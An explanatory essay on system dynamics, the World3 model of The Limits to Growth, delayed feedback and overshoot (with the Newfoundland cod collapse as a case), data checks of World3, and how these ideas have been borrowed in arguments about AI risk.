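# Overshoot, delayed feedback and exponential growth: system dynamics in arguments about AI risk

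## System dynamics and The Limits to Growth

System dynamics is a method for studying how quantities that build up over time, such as populations, savings or pollution, rise and fall when they affect their own growth. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from the late 1950s. It became famous through *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used a computer model of the world to argue that population and the economy would probably grow beyond what the planet can sustain and then fall steeply. Since 2013, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from the book, first as a precedent for warning about an unfamiliar danger and later as a pattern that AI might follow.

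### Stocks, flows and feedback

A household's bank account illustrates all the parts of the method. The balance is a stock, an accumulated quantity measurable at any moment. Wages and interest are flows into it, spending is a flow out, and the balance rises when the inflows exceed the outflow. The family can change a flow in a day, by taking on extra work or cancelling a holiday, but the balance moves only as fast as the flows fill or drain it. Donella Meadows emphasized this slowness in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). A large stock gives people time to experiment and change course, but it also keeps a bad trend going after they have decided to stop it.

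Feedback begins when the size of a stock affects the flows into or out of it. Suppose the account pays 7 percent interest a year. A deposit of $100 earns $7 in the first year, the resulting $107 earns $7.49 in the second, and each year's addition is larger than the last. This is a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes in which growth produces more growth. The 1972 book uses the older name, "positive feedback loop". "Positive" does not mean good here, since an unpaid debt grows in the same way.

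The family also works more hours or spends less when the balance drops too low, and eases off when it is comfortable. This is a balancing loop, which pushes a quantity back toward a goal or limit, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

Balancing loops always act on old information. If the family looks at the account only when the monthly statement arrives, and then needs another month to find extra work, overspending by $100 a week will drain more than $800 before the first correction reaches the account. At $10 a week, it would lose a little over $80. The two months are the delay, the time it takes to perceive a change, decide on a correction and act. Donella Meadows wrote in an essay reprinted by the journal Solutions that the length of a delay matters relative to how fast the stock is changing. She added that delays are usually hard to shorten, so slowing the change is often easier.

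### Exponential growth and doubling time

A reinforcing loop with a constant rate produces exponential growth, in which a stock increases by the same percentage each period. If a miser hides $10 under the mattress each year, the savings grow linearly, because the amount added doesn't depend on the amount already there.

Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is the natural measure of exponential growth. A stock that grows continuously at an annual rate r multiplies by e^(rt) in t years, so it doubles when e^(rt) = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r. As a rule of thumb, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the annual growth rate in percent. A quantity doubles in about 70 years at 1 percent a year, 35 years at 2 percent, and 10 years at 7 percent.

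Meadows and colleagues used growth rates to calculate doubling times for the world's population. In 1650 the population was about half a billion and growing by 0.3 percent a year, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. By 1970 it was 3.6 billion and growing by 2.1 percent a year, a doubling time of 33 years. Population growth had been faster than exponential because the rate itself had risen. Industrial output was growing even faster, at 7 percent a year between 1963 and 1968.

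*The Limits to Growth* illustrates the danger of exponential growth with a French children's riddle. A lily plant in a pond doubles in size every day and will cover the whole surface on day 30. The owner decides to cut it back once it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act. On day 25 the plant covers only about 3 percent of the water, and few owners would see a problem. Joining a second pond of the same size to the first would delay full coverage by only one day.

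### Who built World3

Forrester modeled companies before he modeled the world. Brian Hayes recounts in American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) that Forrester first worked on automatic control, then built the largest digital computer of its time. In 1956 he moved to MIT's management school and began applying the engineering idea of feedback to companies. For example, he attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who responded too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He later wrote books on the dynamics of industry and of cities.

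The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, grew out of a meeting that the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei called in Rome in 1968. Its members believed that the world's major problems were too interconnected for existing institutions to handle one at a time. Forrester attended a Club meeting in 1970, sketched a model of the world economy and ecosystem on the flight home, and had a working prototype, World2, within weeks. He chose to develop it independently. His former student Dennis Meadows assembled an international team at MIT for the Club's own project, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. The team's version, World3, is the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

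### What the model contains

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It starts in 1900 and runs to 2100. Hayes, who translated the program line by line for American Scientist, counted about 150 equations. Twelve of them update stocks, by a rule that any bookkeeper would recognise:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Another 21 set the flows, and the rest carry information from one part of the model to another. Life expectancy, for instance, is calculated by multiplying the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, and is kept between 20 and 80 years. More than 400 constants and table entries set the strength of such links. Some were based on decent data, but others were guesses. The team assumed, for example, that a tenfold rise in global pollution would have almost no effect on lifespan and a hundredfold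 rise would have a large one, after checking that other plausible curves left the model's overall behaviour much the same.

Two reinforcing loops drive the model. More people have more babies, who grow up and have babies of their own. More industrial capital (factories, machines, power plants) produces more output, part of which becomes new capital. Deaths and depreciation act as balancing loops on population and capital, but in 1970 the reinforcing loops were clearly stronger.

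The other sectors connect these loops to food, resources and pollution. Industry supplies tractors and fertilizer, which raise food production, but it also emits pollution, which lowers harvests and shortens lives. Every unit of output uses up some of the resource stock, and as the stock shrinks, extracting the same amount takes more capital. Many of these effects are delayed. A newborn takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, some carcinogens may take 20 years to show their effects, and families in the model take a generation or two to adjust their size to a higher income.

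World3 is very coarse, with one world population not divided by country, one generalized resource and one class of long-lived pollutant. The team accepted this because they wanted to know which of several broad patterns the world would follow as it neared its limits: a smooth approach, an oscillation, or overshoot and collapse. In overshoot, growth passes a limit because the correction comes too late. Collapse is the steep fall that follows when the overshoot has lowered the limit itself, as when deer without predators strip the vegetation they live on.

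### The standard run and the doubled-resources run

For the "standard run" the team assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. Up to 1970 the curves roughly match history, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion and about 95 percent of the 1900 resource stock still in the ground. Growth then depletes the stock quickly. As mines run down, more capital goes into obtaining resources and less is left to invest in new factories, until investment no longer covers depreciation. The loop that drove growth then works in reverse, with less capital producing less output and so less investment. Farms and hospitals decline too, because they have come to depend on fertilizer, equipment and energy from industry. Population keeps rising for a while because of its age structure, until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

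The team ran the model again with twice the resources, in case their original assumption of a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use was too low. Industry grows for longer, and this time pollution stops it. Emissions exceed what the environment can absorb, food production declines, and the death rate rises abruptly. By then, even the doubled resource supply is severely depleted.

The doubling adds little time because consumption grows exponentially. If consumption grows at a rate r, a stock that would last T years at constant use lasts only ln(1 + rT) / r years. At an illustrative growth rate of 4 percent a year, the 250-year supply lasts 60 years and the 500-year supply lasts 76. World3 does not hold the growth of consumption constant, but its results are similar in size. Meadows, Randers and Meadows's *A Synopsis* (2004), a summary of the book's thirty-year update, reports that doubling the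 resources lets industry grow about 20 years longer.

The team went on adding remedies. With plentiful nuclear power and recycling that cut the need for virgin materials to a quarter, pollution again ended growth. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the world ran short of farmland. Doubling crop yields as well let industrial output quadruple, which cancelled the cut in pollution. Even after they added perfect birth control, growth still ended before 2100, with simultaneous crises in land, resources and pollution. Meadows and colleagues concluded that technology alone moved the crisis from one sector to another as long as population and capital were free to grow until something stopped them. They thought people could achieve a stable world by deliberately limiting growth, and that this would be easier the sooner they started.

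### Scenarios and predictions

*The Limits to Growth* insists that none of these runs is a prediction. It deliberately leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and calls the exact timing of events meaningless. It offers the comparison of a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can tell that the ball will slow, turn and fall, but calculating how high it will go or when it will land takes precise measurements of the throw and the wind. World3 was meant to give the first kind of knowledge, which the team thought depended much more on the structure of the feedback loops than on the numbers in them. The book also warns that each run is valid only up to the point where growth ends. After that, the model assumes that people keep the habits of a growing world even while that world is falling apart, and the team did not believe they would. The team therefore had the least confidence in the downward half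 of the curves, which readers tend to remember best.

Hayes objected that, despite its disclaimers, the book makes blunt statements about the future, beginning with its first conclusion, that the planet will reach its limits within a hundred years if present trends continue. The objection has some force. That conclusion is conditional, but the book also calls a sudden, uncontrollable decline the most probable result, and says that without major change growth would "certainly stop" within the next century. It seems fairest to read the book as a conditional forecast of the shape of future growth and decline, with a window about a century wide. Such a forecast is hard to test within a few decades, though it does rule out some outcomes, such as another century of unchanged growth.

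### How the argument reached AI

The shape also made the book easy to apply to other subjects. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, wanted the best version of an objection to its own work: even if such AI may arrive later in the century, how could anyone know so early what to do about it? Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked Jonah Sinick to develop the objection. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) set out Sinick's plan to examine historical cases in which people had looked ten or more years ahead and acted on what they saw. The cases included Svante Arrhenius on climate change in 1896, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and *The Limits to Growth*.

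Sinick published his findings on the book that July, in *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* (2013). He had expected more extreme claims, but he found few strong ones and admired how carefully they were qualified. Critics had often said that the book predicted collapse before 2000 and ignored the fact that scarce materials become expensive and people find substitutes. It made no such prediction, and it discusses prices and substitution at length. Sinick compared the book's authors with MIRI, writing that both groups were trying to cope with a threat that the world had never faced on such a scale and that could arrive with little notice. He also highlighted the book's point that people tend to expect linear change and so miss how suddenly exponential growth becomes a problem.

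The comparison is only about the position of people who give early warnings. Sinick did not identify a stock in AI that was growing toward a limit, or a feedback loop that would correct it too late.

Ten years later, AI had become part of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, a May 2023 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, host Nate Hagens and his guest Daniel Schmachtenberger discussed AI as something that speeds up the whole growth economy. Hagens calls that economy a superorganism, a single energy-seeking entity that nobody steers, and he opens the episode by claiming that AI accelerates its extraction of resources and its pressure on the climate. Schmachtenberger uses the term "metacrisis" for the idea that the main global risks, including AI, share structural and cultural causes. Both men were discussing the same planetary limits as the 1972 book,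 with AI as a new source of gain in the book's reinforcing loops.

Later work used simulations. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025), a workshop paper, added the growth of data centres to a later version of World3. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) compared AI's demand for electricity with the Earth's energy supply. Other models use human limits instead of physical ones. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* (2026) links AI capability to public harm and regulation, while EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats the growth of AI as a race against people's ability to oversee it.

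## How delayed feedback turns growth into overshoot and collapse

Runs of the World3 model usually ended in overshoot and collapse rather than a smooth approach to the limits or an oscillation around them. The outcome depends on how fast the stock grows, how late the correction comes and whether the overshoot lowers the limit.

### The conditions for overshoot and for collapse

Hot water takes a few seconds to reach the tap, so a bather who keeps turning up the heat in the meantime gets scalded. Resilience's *Facing the Limits to Growth*, a text on the thirty-year update of *The Limits to Growth*, uses this as an everyday example of overshoot. Meadows and colleagues give the same three causes at every scale: rapid change, a limit that the system cannot safely pass, and a delay or mistake in the response that should keep it within the limit. The delay can come from inattention, bad data, a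 false theory of how the system works, deliberate deception, or momentum. People can also weaken the signal themselves, for example by buying an air conditioner, which relieves the discomfort of a warming climate without reducing the warming.

Collapse requires a fourth condition, a limit that overshoot can erode. The deer strip the pasture they depend on, whereas the bather does no harm to the water supply and can turn the tap back and try again.

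### The delayed logistic equation

The standard equation for growth toward a limit is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

Here x is the stock, r is its growth rate when x is small, and K is the limit. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero. The bracket depends on the present size of the stock, so a stock that starts below K never exceeds K.

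In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson added a delay. As Ruan (2006), in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics*, explains, the size of a water flea's clutch probably depends on the food available when the eggs form, and other newly hatched fleas may use up the remaining room before those eggs hatch. With a delay D, the equation becomes:

dx/dt = r x(t) [1 − x(t − D)/K]

Suppose the stock has just reached K. The bracket still contains the level from D earlier, which was below K, so the stock keeps growing until D after the crossing, when the value K enters the bracket. By then the stock is above the limit. The bracket now contains values above K, so the stock shrinks. It keeps shrinking for another D after it has fallen back to K, so it undershoots as well. If the delay is short enough, growth slows in time and the stock never reaches K.

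Measuring time in units of the delay D leaves only one parameter in the equation, the product rD. Since r = ln 2 / T, where T is the doubling time, rD is about 0.69 times the number of doubling times in the delay.

| rD | Delay, in doubling times | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | Up to about 0.5 | Smooth approach to the limit |
| From 1/e to π/2 (about 1.57) | About 0.5 to 2.3 | Swings that die out |
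| Above π/2 | More than about 2.3 | Lasting oscillation |

Shizuo Kakutani and Lawrence Markus proved the first boundary in 1958. Edward Wright had shown in 1955 that every positive solution settles at the limit when rD is below 3/2, and conjectured that the same holds up to the second boundary, π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) proved the remaining cases. Beyond π/2, most starting points lead to one repeating cycle, according to *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018).

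A small change in the delay can move a system across the boundary between settling and cycling. In Ruan's simulations, a stock with a growth rate of 0.15 settles at its limit when the delay is 8 time units (rD = 1.2) and cycles indefinitely when the delay is 11 (rD = 1.65). At the boundary, a full cycle lasts four times the delay.

The delayed logistic equation matches the shape of real oscillations better than their details. A. J. Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies in a laboratory for nearly two years, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. The equation needs a delay of about 9 days to produce a 40-day cycle, but the flies take about 15 days to mature. A later model with separate terms for egg-laying and adult deaths gave the right delay.

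### Growth during the delay

A simpler rule gives the size of the overshoot when nothing slows the stock before the response arrives. A stock with doubling time T that keeps growing for a delay D after crossing its limit is multiplied by:

2^(D/T) = e^(rD)

If a stock doubles every six months and the delay is three years, the stock doubles six times during the delay and reaches 64 times the limit. Each year of delay multiplies the stock by 4, whether that year is spent noticing the problem, deciding what to do or doing it.

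The rule gives an upper bound on the peak. In the delayed logistic equation, old readings begin to slow the stock's growth a little before the response is complete. With the same figures (rD of about 4.2), a stock that starts far below the limit peaks at about 24 times the limit.

If the delay is long enough, the oscillation after the peak can destroy the stock even when the limit stays intact. For rD above 3.8, *A proof of Jones' conjecture* gives the length of a cycle as roughly e^(rD)/(rD) delays, which here is about 15 delays, or 46 years. The stock spends most of that time climbing back to the limit at two doublings a year, so it must have fallen to far less than a billionth of the limit, a level at which a real population would have died out.

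### When overshoot erodes the limit

Erosion makes this happen sooner. Suppose a stock starts at its limit of 100 and doubles every year for three years before any correction arrives. Each year, the limit falls by 5 percent of the amount by which the stock exceeds it.

| Year | Stock | Excess over the limit | Loss | Limit after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
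| 2 | 400 | 305 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | 800 | 720 | 36 | 44 |

The stock ends at 18 times what its surroundings can now sustain. If the limit had not fallen, the stock would have ended at 8 times the limit. More than half of the damage comes in the third year. A fourth year would reduce the limit to zero, since a stock of 1,600 would lower it by another 78 points and it has only 44 left.

Returning to the old limit of 100 is no longer enough. If people cut the stock from 800 to 100 at the end of year 3 and hold it there, it still exceeds the new limit by 56. The excess grows by 5 percent a year as the limit sinks, and the limit reaches zero about 12 years later. If the stock had doubled only once in those three years, it would have reached only 200 and the limit would still be about 90.

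Accumulated harm can also make collapse faster than growth. Bardi (2026), in *Human Population Collapse Ahead*, calls this the "Seneca effect" and reproduces it with three stocks: a renewable resource, a population that uses it, and the stress or pollution that the population generates. Stress is low while the population grows, but it is still rising when the population peaks, and it then adds to the deaths from scarcity. The mechanism is plausible, but Bardi's main example is weak. The model fits Ireland's population before and after the famine of 1845 only when the famine is added as an external shock, whereas in overshoot the growth itself is supposed to cause the crisis.

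### The Newfoundland cod fishery

The northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador is a better test, because the records cover both the fish and the decisions about them. Here the growing stock is fishing power: boats, engines, nets and instruments for finding fish. The limit is the yearly catch that the cod can replace, and it drops when too few cod remain to breed.

In the century before 1950, the northern cod fishery took about 250,000 tonnes a year, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament. Then factory trawlers arrived from Europe, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026*, 2026). Foreign fleets took about 80 percent of that year's catch (Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador, *Cod Moratorium*). Schijns, Froese and colleagues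 fitted a population model to catches since 1508 and estimated that the cod could replace at most about 380,000 tonnes a year, less than half the 1968 catch (*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, 2021).

By 1978 the catch had fallen to 139,000 tonnes. Canada had taken control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and the stock began to recover. The industry grew more hopeful too. The government raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and a federal task force expected Canada's quota alone to reach 400,000 by 1987. Schijns and colleagues think a cautious limit at the time would have been about 200,000.

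The correction came in stages. In January 1989, federal scientists concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought and that the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to meet the government's own target for fishing pressure. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to limit job losses. In 1990 an independent panel under Leslie Harris urged a further immediate cut, which the minister rejected because of the hardship it would cause. The government didn't lower the quota to 120,000 tonnes until February 1992, three years after the scientists' advice, and it closed the fishery that July. Emery reports a spawning stock of 1.6 million tonnes in 1962, about 400,000 in 1988, and between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992.

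Catches gave little warning of this. The total was 230,000 tonnes in 1982 and 269,000 in 1988. Research surveys, which also trawl where fish are scarce, did show a decline. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of survey tows bringing up less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 percent in 1981 to 97 percent in 1992. Hauls of more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent of tows until 1992 and then disappeared. The cod were thinning out over most of their range while the densest patches stayed as dense as before. A trawler with electronic fish-finders can go straight to those patches, so its catch per hour stays high until the patches are gone.

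Better equipment also distorts the calculation. If managers measure fishing effort in hours at sea, and new gear doubles the hourly catch from the same number of fish, a steady catch per hour may mean half as many fish. The Harris panel warned in 1990 that heavy investment in the fleet had hidden the true toll of fishing in this way and seemed to justify higher quotas.

Inshore fishermen mostly used traps, fixed nets and lines, so they had to wait for the cod to come to them. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. The inshore fishermen questioned the state of the stock at the time, and in hindsight they look right. But their catch was a noisy signal of the stock, since it was back at 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the closure.

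In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the population from research surveys alone. Commercial catch rates had inflated the official estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. The three years between the scientists' advice and the matching quota seem to be a clearer case of delay. The main problem during those years was that the people in charge did not want to act on the advice.

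Fishing may not have been the only cause of the cod collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada links the wider collapse of the region's marine life to extreme cold as well as overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. In the department's model, the cod's natural death rate peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, enough to kill about 92 percent of them within a year. Schijns and colleagues reply that the cod lived through similar cold from the 1850s to the 1930s with no visible effect on catches. Both accounts could be true if heavy fishing had left the stock too small to withstand conditions it would once have survived.

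The cod have since partly recovered. The spawning stock reached its low in 1995, and the government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, 32 years after closing it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates 542,000 tonnes of spawning fish at the start of 2026, about a third of Emery's figure for 1962, though the two estimates come from different methods. The department classes the stock as healthy, but it has lowered the benchmarks for that label, so the cod's official status has improved more than their numbers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* allows a catch of 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the quota in the mid-1980s.

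Recovery may be slow partly because sparse populations regrow more slowly per fish. Schijns and colleagues include this effect in their model by shrinking the growth rate in proportion to the stock once it falls below a quarter of the unfished level. At 5 percent of the unfished level, cod would grow at about 5 percent a year instead of 25, and would take 14 years to double instead of 3. But the estimated spawning stock nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, helped by warmer water and more capelin, so the effect may be weaker than Schijns and colleagues assume.

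### What breaks the pattern

Some growth slows by itself. Refrigerator sales level off when most households own one, whether or not steel is scarce. If growth levels off well below the limit, a delay in noticing the limit doesn't matter.

People can reduce overshoot by slowing the growth or shortening the delay. The size of the overshoot depends on how many doublings occur during the delay, so halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months and a delay of three years, either change reduces the overshoot from 64 times the limit to 8 times.

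An early signal lets the response begin before the stock reaches the limit. To stop at the limit in this example, people would have to start responding three years ahead, when the stock was at 1/64 of the limit, or less than 2 percent. Almost nothing would be visibly wrong then, so they would be acting on a forecast, which is politically difficult and can lead to significant losses if the forecast is wrong.

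A fast correction helps even if a slower one remains. Ruan considers a version of the delayed logistic equation in which part of the braking depends on the present stock and part on its past level. If the immediate part is at least as strong as the delayed part, the stock returns to its limit after a small disturbance, however long the delay. A quick, partial response may therefore do more for stability than a thorough one that comes years later. The Systems Thinker's *Scenarios of the Future* cites the response to the ozone hole as an example of how quickly the world can change course. But it counts from when people agreed on the need to act, and with the cod, much of the delay came before that agreement.

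Finally, an overshoot does less lasting damage if the limit can recover and the stock falls far enough to let it. In the erosion example, a stock held at 100 keeps eroding a limit of 44. If people cut the stock to 40, and the limit regains a tenth of its remaining loss each year, the limit is back above 80 in ten years.

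## What the data checks on World3 show about warnings

The World3 team published its curves more than fifty years ago, so researchers can now compare them with what happened. Most comparisons have found a good fit. Some writers take this as proof that an unpopular warning can be right, and the point sometimes comes up in arguments about AI.

### World3 as a defence of AI warnings

The lawyer and type designer Matthew Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, argues that critics of "AI doomers" overlook an older and intellectually serious tradition of technological pessimism. One of his examples is a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who thought that as societies grow more complex, the added complexity takes more resources and brings less benefit, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down. The other is *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Butterick points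 out that it had several sequels in which population still collapses, and that *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) got the same result with updated data.

Butterick doesn't claim that this makes AI dangerous. He wonders whether AI poses a new risk or is one form of a risk that others had already predicted. He also hints that software might invent the new energy source that Tainter thought could postpone a collapse. His essay is mostly a plea to take pessimists seriously.

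Explicit appeals of this kind seem rare. Sinick's 2013 comparison didn't depend on the model's accuracy, and popular accounts of the data checks mostly don't mention AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes the opposite appeal. It compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast famines that never came.

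### Turner's comparisons

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, made the first systematic check in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008). He tested World3 only on the years from 1970 to 2000, because the World3 team had used data up to 1970 to set up the model. He compared data on eight variables with three scenarios from the original book. The standard run assumes that past behaviour continues. "Comprehensive technology" adds almost unlimited resources, heavy recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields. "Stabilized world" combines new technology with deliberate limits on family size and industrial growth.

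The standard run was clearly the closest to the data. In 2000 it had the right population, food per person 5 percent too low, industrial output per person 5 percent too high and pollution 15 percent too high. The comprehensive technology scenario had twice the actual food per person and less than half the actual pollution. The stabilized world scenario had a quarter too few people. But the standard run's population was right partly by luck, because its birth and death rates were both too high, the death rate by 40 percent, and the errors cancelled.

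Turner called the match "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. That seems too generous, since he also noted that the economy was still growing in 2000 in every scenario in the book. Thirty years of data had therefore tested the predicted growth but not the predicted collapse. Popular accounts tend to omit this distinction. Smithsonian Magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* summed up his finding as a world "on track for disaster".

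Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended most of the data to 2010 and again found the standard run closest. He acknowledged that matching outputs could not fully validate the model and that its key assumptions also needed checking, so he examined the one that drives the standard run's collapse, the share of capital that goes into extracting resources. In World3 this share stays at 5 percent until about half the resources are gone, then climbs to 50 percent by the time 30 percent remain.

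Turner estimated the real share of capital from the energy return on investment, which is the energy a fuel supplies divided by the energy spent obtaining it. If machines in the energy sector use about as much energy as machines elsewhere, the share is roughly the inverse of this ratio. Published estimates of the ratio for oil ranged from 10 to 20, which gives a share of 5 to 10 percent when about half the oil had been used. This agrees with World3, and it is better evidence than another matching curve because it tests a cause. But it covers only the start of the rise. The collapse depends on how steeply the share rises later, and there was no data on this.

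### Herrington's four scenarios

Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used the 2004 version of World3 and added the doubled-resources run, whose pollution crisis can represent climate change. It also added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, for a total of ten.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Historical averages continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
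| Doubled resources | Twice the original resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast innovation | Moderate decline as technology costs rise | 7 |
| Stabilized world | The same technology and new social priorities | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

Herrington counted a scenario as a closest fit for a variable if it matched the data at least as well as the other scenarios and stayed within fixed margins. The margins were 20 percent for the latest value, 50 percent for the latest rate of change and 20 percent for the average error over the whole period. When scenarios tied, Herrington counted all of them. No scenario met the margins for food or the ecological footprint, so the 20 closest fits in the table come from eight variables. On average, 2.5 of the four scenarios tied for each variable.

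Some of the wins were also very narrow. For human welfare, all four scenarios came within 4 percent of the actual level. Comprehensive technology won because its rate of change was off by 40 percent, inside the margin, while doubled resources and stabilized world were off by 62 and 67 percent. Herrington warned that a single new data point could change this. In her master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), published under her earlier surname, Branderhorst, she wrote that a few more years of data could cancel or even reverse the ranking.

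Part of the agreement between World3 and the data was built in. The World3 team had already recalibrated the model to data up to about 1990. Herrington then scaled data series whose units differed from the model's to match the scenarios in that year, and scaled the welfare index to match in 2000. Scaling is a reasonable way to compare different units, but these adjustments leave only two or three decades in which the curves could diverge. In those decades the world did somewhat better than all four scenarios on some measures. All four scenarios had 10 to 15 percent less food per person than the real world, and a higher death rate.

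In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. She may be right, but neither she nor Turner compared World3 with a simple extrapolation of earlier trends. Extrapolation would also have done well on variables that kept rising smoothly, so it is hard to tell how much of World3's accuracy comes from its feedback loops.

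### How much a good fit should change anyone's mind

Herrington's scenarios barely diverge before 2020, especially her two best fits, and only one of those ends in collapse. A likelihood ratio shows what this means for the evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks collapse has a 20 percent chance and a soft decline 80 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a close fit up to 2020 has a probability of 80 percent if the world is heading for collapse and 75 percent if it is heading for a soft decline. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07, so a close fit raises the chance of collapse from 20 percent to about 21 percent.

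Later data could matter far more, because data support a forecast mainly where rival forecasts predict something different. Suppose industrial output per person has a 60 percent chance of falling by a quarter within ten years if the world is heading for collapse, and a 5 percent chance if it is heading for a soft decline. Seeing that fall would multiply the odds of collapse by 12, raising its probability from 20 to 75 percent. If the ten years passed without it, the probability would drop to about 10 percent. These figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values.

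The example also leaves out a third possibility, that industrial output keeps growing for the rest of the century. None of the four scenarios has this outcome, so counting how often each one fits the data best can't provide evidence against it.

### The 2023 recalibration

Nebel and colleagues fitted the model to the data directly. They used a program to adjust 35 parameters of the 2004 version to match eight data series, mostly covering the past 50 years. The program varied one parameter at a time, reran the model, kept the value that gave the lowest total error and repeated the process. The total error is a weighted average in which population has the largest weight, because its data are the most reliable.

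The total error fell 18 percent, from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719. The errors for industrial output and pollution fell by more than 40 percent. The fit for food and resources got slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled, from 0.089 to 0.178. Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75 to 102 percent, and the delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 to 116 years. These values suggest that some parameter changes were compensating for errors elsewhere in the model.

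The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses because of resource depletion, and the decline begins between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues report that most peaks are higher and come a few years later. The industrial peak comes slightly earlier, and only the pollution peak moves far, by about 50 years. They repeated the recalibration with different weights and different starting values for the resource stock, and got a similar collapse each time.

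This consistency is less impressive than it sounds because the program changed only the numbers in the equations, not their structure. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3's structure makes every growth-based path end in collapse, whether the economy is capitalist or socialist. If so, fitting the model to the years of growth will tend to produce a collapse afterwards, whether or not one will happen in the real world. Nebel and colleagues say that their calibration holds only for the rising part of the curves and that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon".

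Their comparison also disagrees with Herrington's. Using the same version of World3, they found that the standard run fit the data slightly better than the doubled-resources run, with total errors of 0.332 and 0.347. The ranking seems to depend on which data series researchers choose and how they weight them. Recalibrations of the model have also produced differing results. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) fitted the model to data from 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, their results indicated that society had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than the doubled-resources run assumes. Such investments could soften a decline, but Pasqualino and colleagues did not run their version forward to see whether they would.

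### The industrial peak that has not come

In the standard run, industrial output per person falls before food and population do, so it is the best place to look for early signs of collapse. Turner wrote in August 2014 that the run's sharp decline begins in about 2015. His data on industrial output ended in 2007, but he thought the slowdown they showed was consistent with an approaching peak. He suggested that the early stages of collapse might already be under way.

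The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, was sceptical and asked whether anyone would back a prediction that world industrial output per person would fall by 5 percent or more around 2015 and then decline sharply. One reader who agreed with Turner refused, arguing that any decline begins with a tiny drop, but expected absolute world growth to end by 2020.

The projected fall in industrial output did not happen. Industrial output per person was still rising in the last five years of Herrington's data, while in the standard run it had almost stopped rising or begun to fall, so the standard run was not among the closest fits for this variable. In 2023, Nebel and colleagues found slower growth in industrial production but no turning point, although their recalibrated model put the peak at about that time.

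Production was still growing in 2025. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe's Position* (2026) cites United Nations statistics showing that manufacturing grew by nearly 3 percent in 2024. World population grows by about 1 percent a year, so output per person was rising too. The Federation of German Industries' *Industry Report December 2025* found that global industrial production in August 2025 was higher than a month earlier and a year earlier. Output in advanced economies had risen by 3 percent over the first eight months, after two years of decline. The federation also raised its forecast for global growth.

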